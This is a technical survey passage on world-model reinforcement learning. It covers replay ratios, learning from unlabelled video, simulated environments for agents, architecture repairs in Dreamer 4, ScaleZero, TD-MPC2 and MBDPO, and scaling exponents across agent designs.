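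Researchers usually measure reuse by the replay ratio, the number of updates per step of new experience. *R2R2* (2026) reports that standard methods keep this ratio at about 1 to avoid overfitting, while newer ones reach about 20. EfficientZero's ratio is only 1.2 because each update covers 256 positions. Methods with higher ratios add synthetic experience from a model, average over several value functions, or keep the network's internal signals within a fixed range. *R2R2* finds that these techniques mostly stabilize the value function, and that researchers have given much less attention to the decline of the network's internal representation.

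The best ratio differs from game to game. In tests of an agent related to DQN, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found that performance in Breakout peaked at a low ratio and then declined, while performance in Bank Heist kept improving with more reuse. This may be because rewards are sparser in Bank Heist, so repetition strengthens a weak learning signal. A developer therefore can't choose one ratio in advance for a new environment.

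Resetting part of the network is a crude but effective remedy. The agent keeps its stored experience, gives the last layers new random weights, and retrains them on all of that experience, in which early play no longer dominates. According to *FIRE* (2026), SimBa, a strong agent for simulated robots, could not benefit from a replay ratio above 1 without resets. *FIRE* introduces a gentler reset, designed to preserve what the network has learned, which matched or outperformed full resets. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) lists alternatives, including ensembles and reviving only the inactive units.

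The problem also affects much larger networks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) studied language models that learn from automatically checked answers. The models stayed close to their starting point, and what they learned early made it harder to learn difficult math problems later.

The agents in the replay-ratio tests learned a policy or value function without planning, so the exact limits may differ for agents related to MuZero. Reanalysis gives old positions new targets, which should reduce overfitting to outdated targets, but it can't add positions the agent never reached.

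### Learning from video that nobody labelled

Video is abundant, but data that also records actions is scarce. A video of someone opening a drawer shows how drawers move, but not the forces that the person's hand applied. Researchers hope that a world model can learn most of its physics from such video and then need only a little labelled data to connect an agent's actions to what it has learned.

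V-JEPA 2 follows this plan in two stages. In the first, Assran and colleagues trained an image encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They hid parts of each video, and the network predicted the features of the hidden parts. This training used no action data, so at this stage the model could complete a scene but couldn't predict how a robot's command would change it.

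The second stage used less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people operate a robot arm by remote control. The recordings contained about 23,000 attempts, including failures. Assran and colleagues used no rewards, task descriptions or success labels. They treated the change in the gripper's position between two frames as the action, and trained a predictor to estimate the next frame's features from it. The failures were useful because they showed what happens when a grasp goes wrong.

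They then tested the model in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, without collecting any data there. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot policy trained on over a million recorded attempts and then on all of Droid, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Cosmos, the video generator that did poorly in the planning comparison, had trained on 20 million hours of video, far more than V-JEPA 2, before training on the robot data. These systems differ in design as well as data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more video, but it does show that a model trained on more video can still perform worse.

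Training on only 62 hours of data also left the model sensitive to camera position. It has to infer from the image which way "left" is for the robot, and the robot's base is often out of view. Assran and colleagues manually tried several camera positions until they found one that worked.

### How many hours of actions a world model needs

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap measured the need for action labels in a controlled experiment. They trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, giving it the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only some of the video and a placeholder for the rest. Action labels let the model learn to narrow its predictions, which otherwise have to cover everything the player might do next.

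They scored each model on video it had not seen, by giving it the actions and comparing its next 16 frames with the real ones. One measure, PSNR, compares the images pixel by pixel. The other, SSIM, compares local patterns of light and contrast. On both scales, 0% is a model that never saw an action and 100% is a model that saw them all:

| Action labels in training | Tested on | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
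| 10 hours | Ordinary play | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | Ordinary play | 85% | 100% |
| Overworld only | Nether and End | 76% | 80% |

Adding action labels to 100 hours of video, 4% of the total, gave most of the benefit of labelling all of it. The labelled hours were the first in the dataset, so they covered fewer players and worlds than a random selection would have.

The last row tests how well the learned control carries over to scenes without action labels. Most play in Minecraft takes place in the Overworld, a dimension with forests and oceans. The other two dimensions are the Nether, a cavern of lava and red rock, and the End, a landscape of yellow blocks and black towers. Hafner and colleagues gave the model videos of all three but actions only for the Overworld. It still learned about four-fifths of what it would have learned with action labels for the other two. The unlabelled video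 was essential, because a model that had never seen the Nether generated it poorly.

The result is encouraging, but the test covers only sixteen frames, or 0.8 seconds of play. It measures whether the model responds correctly to the next few commands, not whether an agent could learn a long task inside that model. The version of Dreamer 4 that mined diamonds had action labels for all 2,541 hours of video. The controls also work the same way in all three Minecraft dimensions, whereas a robot with a different arm would need new labels for its own controls.

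Another way to use unlabelled video is to guess the actions. For its Minecraft agent VPT, OpenAI trained a network on labelled play and used it to label 270,000 hours of YouTube videos. In Hafner and colleagues' comparison, a newer agent that only imitated the 2,541 hours of correctly labelled play got further than VPT. The newer agent also had a better design, so the gain isn't due to label quality alone.

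### Generated environments

Once a world model is good enough, it can produce experience itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies this idea to language agents. Its world model is a language model that simulates the environment. When an agent enters a terminal command, searches the web or taps a phone screen, the model writes what the computer would return.

The training data came from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment. The team ran many of these interactions itself on real machines and took others from public logs and its earlier agents. It then discarded or ignored much of this data. It removed steps in which a slow system had left the screen unchanged, because they would teach the model that actions have no effect. It also trained the model on only 5% of the text in tool replies that merely repeated the agent's request. The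 last stage of training used just 92,308 interactions.

The team next used the larger of its two world models, with 397 billion parameters, to train agents with 35 billion. The agents practised in simulation, and the team tested them on separate tasks. All scores are out of 100:

| Test | Before | After simulated training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | 50.3 | 45.6 with a live search engine |
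| MCPMark (using software tools) | 21.5 | 33.8 | 24.6 with plain simulation |
| Tool Decathlon (using software tools) | 32.4 | 36.1 | 31.5 with plain simulation |
| Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.7 with an ordinary language model as simulator |
| QwenClawBench (everyday computer work) | 47.9 | 55.0 | 47.8 with an ordinary language model as simulator |

WideSearch provides the only direct comparison with a real environment. After the same 60 training steps, the agent trained in the simulation was almost 5 points ahead of the one trained with a real search engine. The simulation was harder in a useful way, though not more accurate than the real web. The team had told the world model to hint at answers in its search results without giving them away, so the agent learned to open full pages, and its page visits rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. The agent with the live search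 engine could often read the answer in the results, and its page visits fell to 1.5.

The facts in the simulated searches were fictional. For each of 1,000 invented worlds, the team created a database of 300 to 500 rows, and the world model had to keep its answers consistent with that database. The agent therefore couldn't answer from memory or mistake the simulator's inventions for facts about the real world.

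The controlled simulation told the world model what the hidden files, permissions and databases contained, and which errors to introduce. Simulation without these instructions raised the MCPMark score by only 3 points and slightly lowered the Tool Decathlon score. *Qwen-AgentWorld* concludes that the description of the starting state is the bottleneck. This matches the earlier finding that a simulated shop became reliable once it started from real search results. The descriptions came from tasks that strong agents had completed in real environments, so simulation can produce more experience from real data but still depends on having some.

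A live search engine with equally limited results might have closed the gap on WideSearch. The world model is also far from accurate. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s own benchmark, it scored 58.7 out of 100 overall, slightly ahead of the best general-purpose model tested, but only 37.8 at simulating web search. Training with it still produced a better search agent, so an agent can learn a general skill from a simulator that gets many details wrong. A planner that relies on each prediction to choose its next move can tolerate less error.

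### Does a robot need a million hours?

Robots lack the millions of logged commands that language agents can draw on. At a forum on world models in October 2026, Huang Guan, the founder of the Chinese company GigaAI, said that generating realistic video is now fairly mature but generating effective actions is not. Huang argued that the field must scale up and have at least a million hours of action data before it can take the next step. In *L1相对成熟、L2已见曙光*, a report for the business outlet Yicai, Hu (2026) also describes a panel guest who warned against expanding data blindly. The guest thought developers should pay attention to how dense the information in the data is and what representation the model should learn from it.

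A million hours is about 150 times the 6,692 hours of recorded actions used for RoboJEPA, and 16,000 times what V-JEPA 2 used. If one person operates a robot for 2,000 hours a year, collecting a million hours would take 500 people a year. That is expensive, but a large company could afford it. Huang's company builds world models, and the report includes no calculation to support the number.

Hours of video seem to be a poor measure of how useful training data is. When Assran and colleagues filtered a large collection of YouTube videos to keep scenes resembling those in a few well-chosen datasets, average accuracy at recognizing images and actions rose by 1.4 points. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million raised it by 1.0 point. Their final mix drew 5.6% of its samples from 168 hours of short clips of people handling objects, and 18.8% from a YouTube collection that held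 1.6 million hours before filtering. However, these accuracy tests measured recognition, not planning, and the largest models gained more from the full mix than from the filtered videos alone.

Dreamer 4's experiment also suggests that a million labelled hours aren't necessary, at least where the same controls work everywhere. V-JEPA 2's 62 hours were enough for simple tabletop tasks with one type of robot arm.

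Huang's case is stronger for robots that have to do many things. RoboJEPA's developers blamed repeated data when its error levelled off. Many more hours of data would reduce that repetition if they showed new objects, places and movements. Internet video can show what those things look like, but it doesn't record how hard a robot should grip an object, and each new robot body needs its own action data. No one in this debate has compared robot datasets of equal length but different variety, so it is unknown whether such robots need ten thousand hours of data or ten million.

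Such a comparison should also vary the share of mistakes in the data. People who operate robots to collect data usually try to succeed, so a million hours of it could contain few examples of what happens after a bad grasp or a push in the wrong direction. A policy that imitates people can do without most of those examples, but a planner needs them because it evaluates such actions at every step.

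## Network designs that limited growth, and their replacements

More varied data helps an agent only if its network can learn from it. The Dreamer, UniZero and TD-MPC agents all had problems with more varied data, more tasks or more parameters, so researchers replaced part of each design. If the replacement fixed the problem, the old part was the cause. A problem that no replacement could fix would be evidence against the whole approach of acting through a learned model.

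### Dreamer 3 and its recurrent network

Dreamer 3, also written DreamerV3, improves its policy by imagination training. Its world model is built around a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $z$ is a compressed description of one image, $a$ is the action and $h$ is the memory. The model predicts the next $z$ from $h$ alone, so it can continue predicting without new images. Each predicted step takes little computation, but $h$ has to hold all the information the model keeps from earlier steps.

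*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of this design, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, on Crafter, a survival game, and on one task in a set of 3D environments. Larger versions scored higher and needed less play to learn.

Hafner and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their 2025 Dreamer 4 paper that Dreamer 3's architecture could not fit complex real-world data. This is compatible with the Crafter result, because Crafter is much less varied than real video. But the evidence for the limit is weak, because they show videos generated by both agents side by side without measuring how a larger Dreamer 3 would do on the new data.

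Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer was not enough by itself to improve performance. According to *DreamFormer* (2026), an earlier agent called TransDreamer made this change and performed about as well as Dreamer 3's predecessor. Its test tasks may have been simple enough for either network.

### What Dreamer 4 uses instead

Dreamer 4's world model has two parts, with 2 billion parameters in total. The tokenizer, which has 400 million of them, compresses each video frame. A Minecraft frame of 360 × 640 pixels contains about 690,000 colour values, and the tokenizer reduces them to 256 tokens of 32 numbers each. During training, up to 90% of the patches in each frame are hidden, and the tokenizer has to reconstruct the whole frame. Hafner and colleagues found that this made objects in the generated videos more spatially consistent.

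The dynamics model is a 1.6-billion-parameter transformer that predicts the next frame's tokens from earlier frames and actions. It can attend directly to any of the last 192 frames, so it doesn't have to compress them into a single memory.

It generates each frame by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. In training, the network sees mixtures of noise $x_0$ and a real frame $x_1$:

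$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

and learns which direction leads from the mixture to the clean frame. At the 64 steps per frame typical of diffusion and 20 frames a second, the model would have to run 1,280 times for every second of play.

Dreamer 4 needs four steps per frame because its network also takes the step size $d$ as an input and learns to make large steps. The smallest steps learn from real frames. Each larger step learns to end up where two steps of half the size would:

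$$f(x_\tau,\tau,d) \approx \tfrac12\Big[f(x_\tau,\tau,\tfrac d2) + f(x',\tau+\tfrac d2,\tfrac d2)\Big], \qquad x' = x_\tau + \tfrac d2\, f(x_\tau,\tau,\tfrac d2)$$

where $f$ is the predicted direction. A step of 1/4 thus imitates two steps of 1/8, which imitate steps of 1/16, and so on. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes another way to save time, in which a system called Horizon Imagination removes the noise from several future frames in parallel.

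Fast generation is no use if accumulated errors ruin the video. Hafner and colleagues noticed that predicting the direction produced fine-grained errors that built up over long videos, so they had the network predict the clean frame and calculated the direction from that. They also added a little noise to past frames during generation, so that the model would rely less on small details it may have got wrong.

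### Which changes mattered

Hafner and colleagues started from a plain diffusion transformer and added their changes one after another. They trained each version for 48 hours and measured its speed on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The last column is a standard measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones (lower is better).

| Version | Frames per second | Distance from real video |
|---|---|---|
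| Plain diffusion transformer, 64 steps per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| The same with 4 steps | 9.1 | 875 |
| + training for large steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| + predicting clean frames and measuring the loss on them | 9.1 | 151 |
| + more weight on less noisy examples | 9.1 | 102 |
| + mostly short training clips | 9.1 | 80 |
| + cheaper attention | 30.1 | 91 |
| Final version, with 256 tokens per frame instead of 64 | 21.4 | 57 |

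The training objective made the largest difference. Changing it reduced the distance from 875 to 102 with the same network and number of steps. When Hafner and colleagues trained the final architecture with the usual objective, the distance rose from 57 to 124.

The later rows are harder to interpret, because a faster design also gets more training in 48 hours. An update took 9.8 seconds at first and 0.4 seconds after the changes to attention, which allows about 430,000 updates instead of 18,000. The time saved also made room for the extra tokens, which reduced the distance from 91 to 57.

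The final model runs at 21 frames a second, slightly faster than Minecraft itself. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The same person completed 5 inside the large version of Oasis and none inside Lucid, another Minecraft model, which runs at 44 frames a second.

### Diamonds from recorded play

To find a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make better and better tools, and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned to do it from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without playing the game itself.

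After training the world model, Hafner and colleagues taught it to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 smaller tasks. They then froze the transformer and improved the policy in imagination, with a penalty for straying far from the players' behaviour. They tested this agent and several imitators in 1,000 hour-long episodes each:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
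| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with imagination training | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Learning to predict video raised the agent's success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%, and practice in imagination then raised it to 29.0%. The agent obtained a diamond in seven of 1,000 episodes, which shows that it can do so but not that it does so reliably.

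Dreamer 4 also had help with the long task. During the test, it followed a fixed list of 25 subgoals written by its designers, from collecting logs to mining the diamond. It had to carry out these subgoals but not work them out itself.

Every Dreamer 3 agent trained on Minecraft had already found diamonds, so Dreamer 4's finding them doesn't by itself show that the new architecture was necessary. The Dreamer 3 agents learned from 100 million steps of their own play, with small images, a readout of the inventory and simplified crafting commands. Dreamer 4 used full-size images and ordinary controls and could not experiment in the game, so its world model had to be accurate enough to stand in for the game.

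The obstacle to scaling Dreamer could be replaced without abandoning its basic method of learning a policy in imagination. Hafner and colleagues kept that method and changed the world model's network and training objective.

### One network for many games

UniZero is a descendant of MuZero that combines the dynamics and prediction functions in a single transformer and still chooses actions by tree search. It works well when each game has its own agent. Pu, Niu and colleagues trained one UniZero agent on eight Atari games at once (*One Model for All Tasks*, 2026). The agent learned simple games such as Pong, but its score in Seaquest rose and then collapsed.

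One cause they identify is gradient conflict. Each task produces a gradient, which determines how the shared weights should change to improve that task, and training adds the gradients together. Two tasks conflict when their gradients point in partly opposite directions, so that the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert} < 0$$

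Suppose an agent is learning two games with a network that has two weights. Its performance on game A would improve if the weights moved by (3, 1), and on game B if they moved by (−1, 1). The cosine between these changes is about −0.45. Their sum is (2, 2), which helps A but does nothing for B, because B's gain from the second weight cancels its loss from the first. If A's gradient doubles, A's change becomes (6, 2), the sum becomes (5, 3), and B gets worse. An easy game with large gradients can therefore stop the agent from improving at a hard game, or undo what it has learned about it.

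During the collapse in Seaquest, the number of inactive units in the transformer jumped and latent states grew out of control. Both are signs of lost plasticity, though the timing doesn't prove that they caused the collapse.

Pu and colleagues tested several fixes on the eight games. Giving the network a label for each game sped up early learning but didn't prevent the decline. A different image encoder made no significant difference. Adjusting the gradients directly to reduce conflict helped in some games but lengthened each training step by about 40%. Limiting the size of the latent state prevented the collapse but lowered the final scores.

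The most effective repair was a mixture of experts. It replaces some of the transformer's layers with several parallel networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each input $x$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i G_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

$E_i$ is the output of expert $i$, and $G_i$ is the router's weight for it, which is zero for most experts. Only the selected experts learn from a given input, so when two games use different experts, training on one doesn't overwrite the other's weights in those layers.

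Pu and colleagues also derive an approximate upper bound on the expected conflict between two tasks. If one task uses $a$ experts, the other uses $b$, and they share $U$, the bound is $U/(ab)$ times the worst conflict within any single expert. For two tasks that use four experts each and share one, that factor is 1/16. The tasks still share the attention layers, but Pu and colleagues measured less conflict in neighbouring parts of the network too.

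The resulting agent, ScaleZero, combines the experts with a new image encoder and a standard normalization of the latent state. The Atari scores below are percentages of the human level over 26 games. The Control Suite scores are averages over 18 simulated control tasks, with a maximum of 1,000.

| Agent | Atari mean | Atari median | Control Suite mean | Control Suite median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
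| UniZero, one agent per task | 38% | 21% | 787 | 875 |
| UniZero, one agent for all games | 31% | 16% | – | – |
| ScaleZero, one agent per benchmark | 39% | 16% | 770 | 887 |

The experts brought the mean Atari score back to the level of separate agents, but the median did not improve. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a few games that need a lot of exploration. On the Control Suite, ScaleZero did better than separate agents on 5 tasks, equally well on 2 and worse on 11, mostly by small margins. It matched them on three of four text adventures and scored slightly lower on the fourth.

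The separate agents also scored far below EfficientZero's mean of 194% on the same 26 Atari games. ScaleZero therefore shows that one network can handle many tasks with little loss in performance, but not that it can play Atari well.

ScaleZero needs less experience when its training procedure stops collecting data for solved tasks, freezes what the network has learned, and adds small sets of new weights for the remaining tasks. On the Control Suite, this version matched the performance of the separate agents with 71.5% of the experience that the original ScaleZero needed.

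UniZero's collapse came largely from the dense layers that all its tasks shared. ScaleZero still learns a model and searches it in the same way, so the results give no reason to blame planning.

### TD-MPC2 from 1 million to 317 million parameters

In the original TD-MPC, training sometimes broke down because gradients grew without limit. TD-MPC2 prevents this partly by normalizing the latent state. It divides the state into small groups of numbers and converts each group into positive values that add up to 1:

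$$g_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the largest number in the group dominates. This rule keeps the numbers from growing however many steps a plan has. Hansen and colleagues found the normalization essential for stable training. It is the same limit on the latent state that lowered UniZero's final scores, so a repair that one agent needs can hold another back.

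TD-MPC2 also predicts rewards and values as categories on a logarithmic scale, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate the others. When it is trained on many tasks, it learns a short vector for each task and ignores action inputs that the agent's body doesn't have.

Hansen and colleagues then trained agents of five sizes on 80 tasks, using 545 million recorded steps from 240 single-task agents. The score is an average over all tasks, out of 100:

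| Parameters | Training time on one consumer GPU | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.7 days | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 4.2 days | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 5.3 days | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 12 days | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 33 days | 70.6 |

Every increase in size raised the score, whereas enlarging TD-MPC often had not. Hansen and colleagues describe the score as roughly linear in the logarithm of the parameter count and see no sign that it has levelled off. But the last increase fits that description poorly. Going from 19 million to 48 million parameters added 10.9 points, while making the agent another 6.6 times larger added only 2.6.

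Increasing an agent's size might help more with a larger set of tasks. After 20,000 steps of practice on each of 10 new tasks, a 19-million-parameter agent already trained on 70 others did about twice as well as an agent starting from scratch. Hansen and colleagues expect broader generalization to require several orders of magnitude more tasks than existed in 2023.

### Replacing the planner with a diffusion policy

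After those repairs, TD-MPC2's planner still picked actions that the value function had not learned to evaluate. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* that this mismatch also limits how well the agent scales. Their agent, MBDPO, keeps TD-MPC2's kind of world model but replaces the planner.

MBDPO's policy starts from a random sequence of actions and improves it by removing noise in steps, much as Dreamer 4 generates a frame. During training, MBDPO samples many sequences around the current one, runs them through the world model, and gives sequence $i$ the weight

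$$w_i = \frac{e^{G_i/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{G_j/\kappa}}$$

The score $G_i$ is the predicted reward plus the value of the last state, minus a penalty for actions unlike those in the training data. The setting $\kappa$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best sequences. With $\kappa = 1$, a sequence that scores 2 points more than another gets about 7.4 times the weight. The weighted average gives the direction in which to change the actions, and a network learns to predict that direction. When the agent acts, it runs this network instead of searching the world model.

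Cheng and colleagues trained MBDPO with 1.7 million to 340 million parameters on the same sets of tasks. On the 80 tasks, its score rose with every increase in size and stayed above TD-MPC2's. With 21 million parameters and the penalty switched off, MBDPO scored 75.3, while TD-MPC2 scored 57.1 at a similar size. MBDPO's score was also higher than the 70.6 that Hansen and colleagues reported for a TD-MPC2 agent 15 times larger. The 57.1 is identical to the figure Hansen and colleagues published, so MBDPO and the similar-sized TD-MPC2 agent may not have had the same amount of training.

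The agent's lead over TD-MPC2 shrank as both models grew, so the better policy did not make the agent improve faster with size. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a larger, more accurate world model helps TD-MPC2's search more. The cap of 100 on scores would also narrow the gap. In power-law terms, the better policy seems to have improved the coefficient more than the exponent, but five model sizes with capped scores are too little data to fit either.

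On a smaller set of 30 tasks, both agents got worse at 340 million parameters. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models had exhausted the 345 million steps of data. Changing the planner did not help there, and they have not tested whether more data would.

Whether diffusion helps such an agent depends on which component it replaces and how the agent uses it. Dreamer 4 benefited from a diffusion world model, and MBDPO from a diffusion policy. *Valdi* (2026) uses diffusion for the dynamics function inside a planner like TD-MPC's. With one diffusion step, the agent controlled its tasks as well as one with an ordinary network. Adding steps increased the variety of futures it predicted but made planning worse.

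TD-MPC2's difficulties thus had at least two sources. One was its normalization and value prediction, ordinary components whose improvement let the agent grow. The other was the planner, which is closer to the core of the design. MBDPO still relies on a learned world model, but like Dreamer, it uses that model during training and acts without search.

### Failures that no replacement has cured

Dreamer 4's clearest remaining failure is long-term memory. Its input covers 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, which is six times as long as in earlier Minecraft models but only 1/125 of a 20-minute search for a diamond. Anything that left the screen more than 9.6 seconds ago is no longer in the input. Items in the inventory also sometimes change for no reason. Dreamer 3's recurrent memory has no fixed cutoff, so the new design introduced this limit while removing another.

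Researchers have built Dreamer-type agents with recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models, a newer kind of network intended for long sequences. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) experiments with all three and still treats memory as a problem. That makes memory the best candidate for a failure that persists across network designs, but there are few candidates so far, and nothing suggests that a learned model can't have a good memory.

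Agents that don't plan pose a more direct challenge to the family. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared MR.Q, which learns to predict but doesn't search, with Newt, a successor to TD-MPC2 trained on hundreds of tasks. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks after 10 million steps of experience, and kept its advantage in selected runs of up to 50 million steps.

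Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that agents like Newt succeed mainly because of what the network learns by predicting, rather than because of planning. They also trained PPO, a standard agent with no world model, at four sizes on two simulated bodies. Making it larger brought little or no benefit, but adding prediction to its training improved its performance at every size.

However, an agent with neither planning nor learned predictions also matched or beat Newt in the four groups where Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested it. Newt may simply learn slowly, since its developers had trained it for 100 million steps. Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared different agents rather than switching planning on and off in Newt at several sizes, so their results show that planning is unnecessary for good scores on these tasks, but not that it stops an agent from scaling.

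## Whether a scaling law found for one architecture holds for another

Dreamer 3, TD-MPC2 and RoboJEPA's predictors all improved when their developers made them larger, but the claim that agents with learned world models "scale" can mean three different things. The weakest is that performance rises smoothly as an agent gets more resources. A stronger claim is that two designs share an exponent, so the same proportional increase in compute brings the same proportional gain. The strongest is that they also share a coefficient, so they need the same compute to reach a given level of performance. Predicting one design's results from another's requires all three to be true.

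### Smooth improvement

For years, making reinforcement learning agents larger did not reliably make them better. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, a forum post from early 2023, notes that MuZero Reanalyze got worse at some tasks as its network grew. It also describes two DeepMind agents that did improve with size, Dreamer 3 and Adaptive Agent (AdA). AdA learns unfamiliar tasks in a 3D world within a few tries.

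Even for a single architecture, the benefit of size can depend on the training environment and method. Larger AdA agents did worse than smaller ones when they trained only in a flat room. A version with a 265-million-parameter transformer learned almost nothing from scratch, but it outperformed smaller versions when it could imitate a small, already trained agent.

Whether improvement looks smooth also depends on the measure. Zheng and colleagues could extrapolate their agents' Elo ratings but not their average scores. Hilton and colleagues measured intrinsic performance in equivalent compute. By definition, their best agents improve in proportion to compute on this measure, so it can't be used to test whether improvement is smooth. They found independent evidence of smooth improvement in CoinRun, a game where the agent either reaches a coin or doesn't. For the best network sizes, the ratio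 of failures to successes was inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.40 on easy levels and 0.48 on hard ones.

Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment. In Craftax, a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one. Zheng and colleagues connect this reversal to ray interference, in which progress on one part of a task holds back learning on another. A task with many such parts might have many reversals.

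### Exponents for the best model size

The most widely reported exponent describes how the best model size grows with training compute:

| System | Performance measure | Size measure | Exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Prediction loss | Parameters | About 0.50 | DeepMind's Chinchilla study |
| World model, 256 tokens per image | Prediction loss | Parameters | 0.49 | Pearce and colleagues |
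| World model, 540 tokens per image | Prediction loss | Parameters | 0.62 | Pearce and colleagues |
| AlphaZero, Connect Four and Pentago | Elo | Parameters | 0.62 and 0.63 | Neumann and Gros |
| Model-free agents, Procgen video games | Equivalent compute | Parameters | 0.40 to 0.65 | Hilton and colleagues |
| Model-free agents, digit game | Equivalent compute | Parameters | 0.66 to 0.80 | Hilton and colleagues |
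| Model-free agents, Dota 2 | Equivalent compute | Parameters | 0.76 | Hilton and colleagues |
| Model-free agents, Starpilot and Craftax | Elo | FLOPs per frame | 0.44 and 0.43 | Zheng and colleagues |
| RoboJEPA | Rollout error | Parameters | Not reported | Zholus and colleagues |

An exponent of 0.40 means a network 6.3 times larger for a hundredfold increase in compute, while 0.80 means one 40 times larger. Hilton and colleagues suggest that careful measurement might give about 0.5 in every domain, but consider their own results inconclusive. Zheng and colleagues provide a better test, because they adjusted the batch size and learning rate for each budget and trained every configuration ten times. Both of their exponents are slightly below 0.5.

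Pearce and colleagues found evidence against a universal exponent when they trained small transformers on Shakespeare and changed only the training signal. The exponent was 0.63 when the network had to predict every character. It fell to 0.15 when the network learned only from the last of every 16 characters and only had to say which of two random groups that character belonged to. The largest of these models had 17 million parameters, and most did not train for long enough to give a precise estimate. Even so, such a large drop is hard to explain if every task has the same exponent.

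The table also doesn't show how fast each system improves. AlphaZero's 0.62 is the ratio of its two strength exponents, 0.55 for compute and 0.88 for network size. If another agent's strength grew only as $C^{0.275}$ and $N^{0.44}$, its best network size would grow with compute at the same rate as AlphaZero's, but each tenfold increase in compute would add half as many Elo points as it does for AlphaZero.

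The match between AlphaZero's 0.62 and the larger world model's 0.62 therefore means little, especially because AlphaZero's figure comes from playing strength and the world model's comes from prediction loss. Neumann and Gros found that their networks' loss on positions labelled by a game solver poorly predicted how playing strength scaled.

### How measurement changes the exponent

Differences in fitting method can look like differences in architecture. The exponent for Pearce and colleagues' imitation networks rose from 0.32 to 0.66 when each image became a single vector instead of 540 tokens. But they got the first exponent by fitting a formula to whole training curves, and the second by fitting a line through the best models at each compute budget. Using the formula for both gives exponents of 0.32 and 0.47, so more than half of the apparent gap came from the fitting method.

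Parameter counts can also make architectures look more different than they are. Hilton and colleagues enlarged their Procgen networks either by widening the layers or by adding more of them. The best deep network for a given compute budget had a much smaller parameter count than the best wide one, largely because they left the final layer out of the count for the deeper networks. That layer holds 16% to 90% of the parameters but does at most 2% of the arithmetic. When they measured size in FLOPs per forward pass instead, the two sets of results became much more similar.

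Parameter count also doesn't measure the compute per input of a mixture-of-experts model such as ScaleZero, which uses only some of its parameters for each input. FLOPs per pass is still an incomplete measure of a planner's compute, because a single decision can take thousands of passes.

Scaling results also depend on what researchers count as compute. At equal total compute, the best AdA agent was a mid-sized one whose transformer had about 57 million parameters. AdA's developers attributed this to a poorly optimized component whose compute use grew too quickly with agent size. When they excluded that component's compute, efficiency kept improving up to the largest agent.

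Stopping training too early tends to favour small networks, because large ones take longer to show their advantage. In Hilton and colleagues' law, the best size grows as

$$N_{opt} \propto C^{\,1/(1+\alpha_N/\alpha_E)}$$

where $\alpha_N$ describes the gain from a larger network and $\alpha_E$ the gain from more experience. In the digit game, $\alpha_E$ came out much lower when they fitted the law to the early or middle part of training. Suppose both constants are really 0.5, which gives a size exponent of 0.5. If someone stops early and measures $\alpha_E$ as 0.25, the size exponent appears to be 0.33. In the versions with long horizons, the larger networks never reached the point where they were the best choice for their budget, so Hilton and colleagues think those exponents are probably too low.

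### Hex and Connect Four

Even the same algorithm can improve with compute at very different rates. With AlphaZero-style training, playing strength grew roughly as $C^{1.3}$ in Jones's Hex experiments and as $C^{0.55}$ in Neumann and Gros's experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, where $C$ is training compute. An agent with 100 times its opponent's training compute would have about 400-to-1 odds of winning in Hex but only 13-to-1 odds in Connect Four.

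Neumann and Gros say the reason is unclear. They suggest that the games themselves might explain it, or the networks, since they varied only the width while Jones varied width and depth together. Draws, which are possible in Connect Four but not in Hex, may also contribute because they keep players' ratings closer together. Training networks of fixed depth on Hex would test the network explanation.

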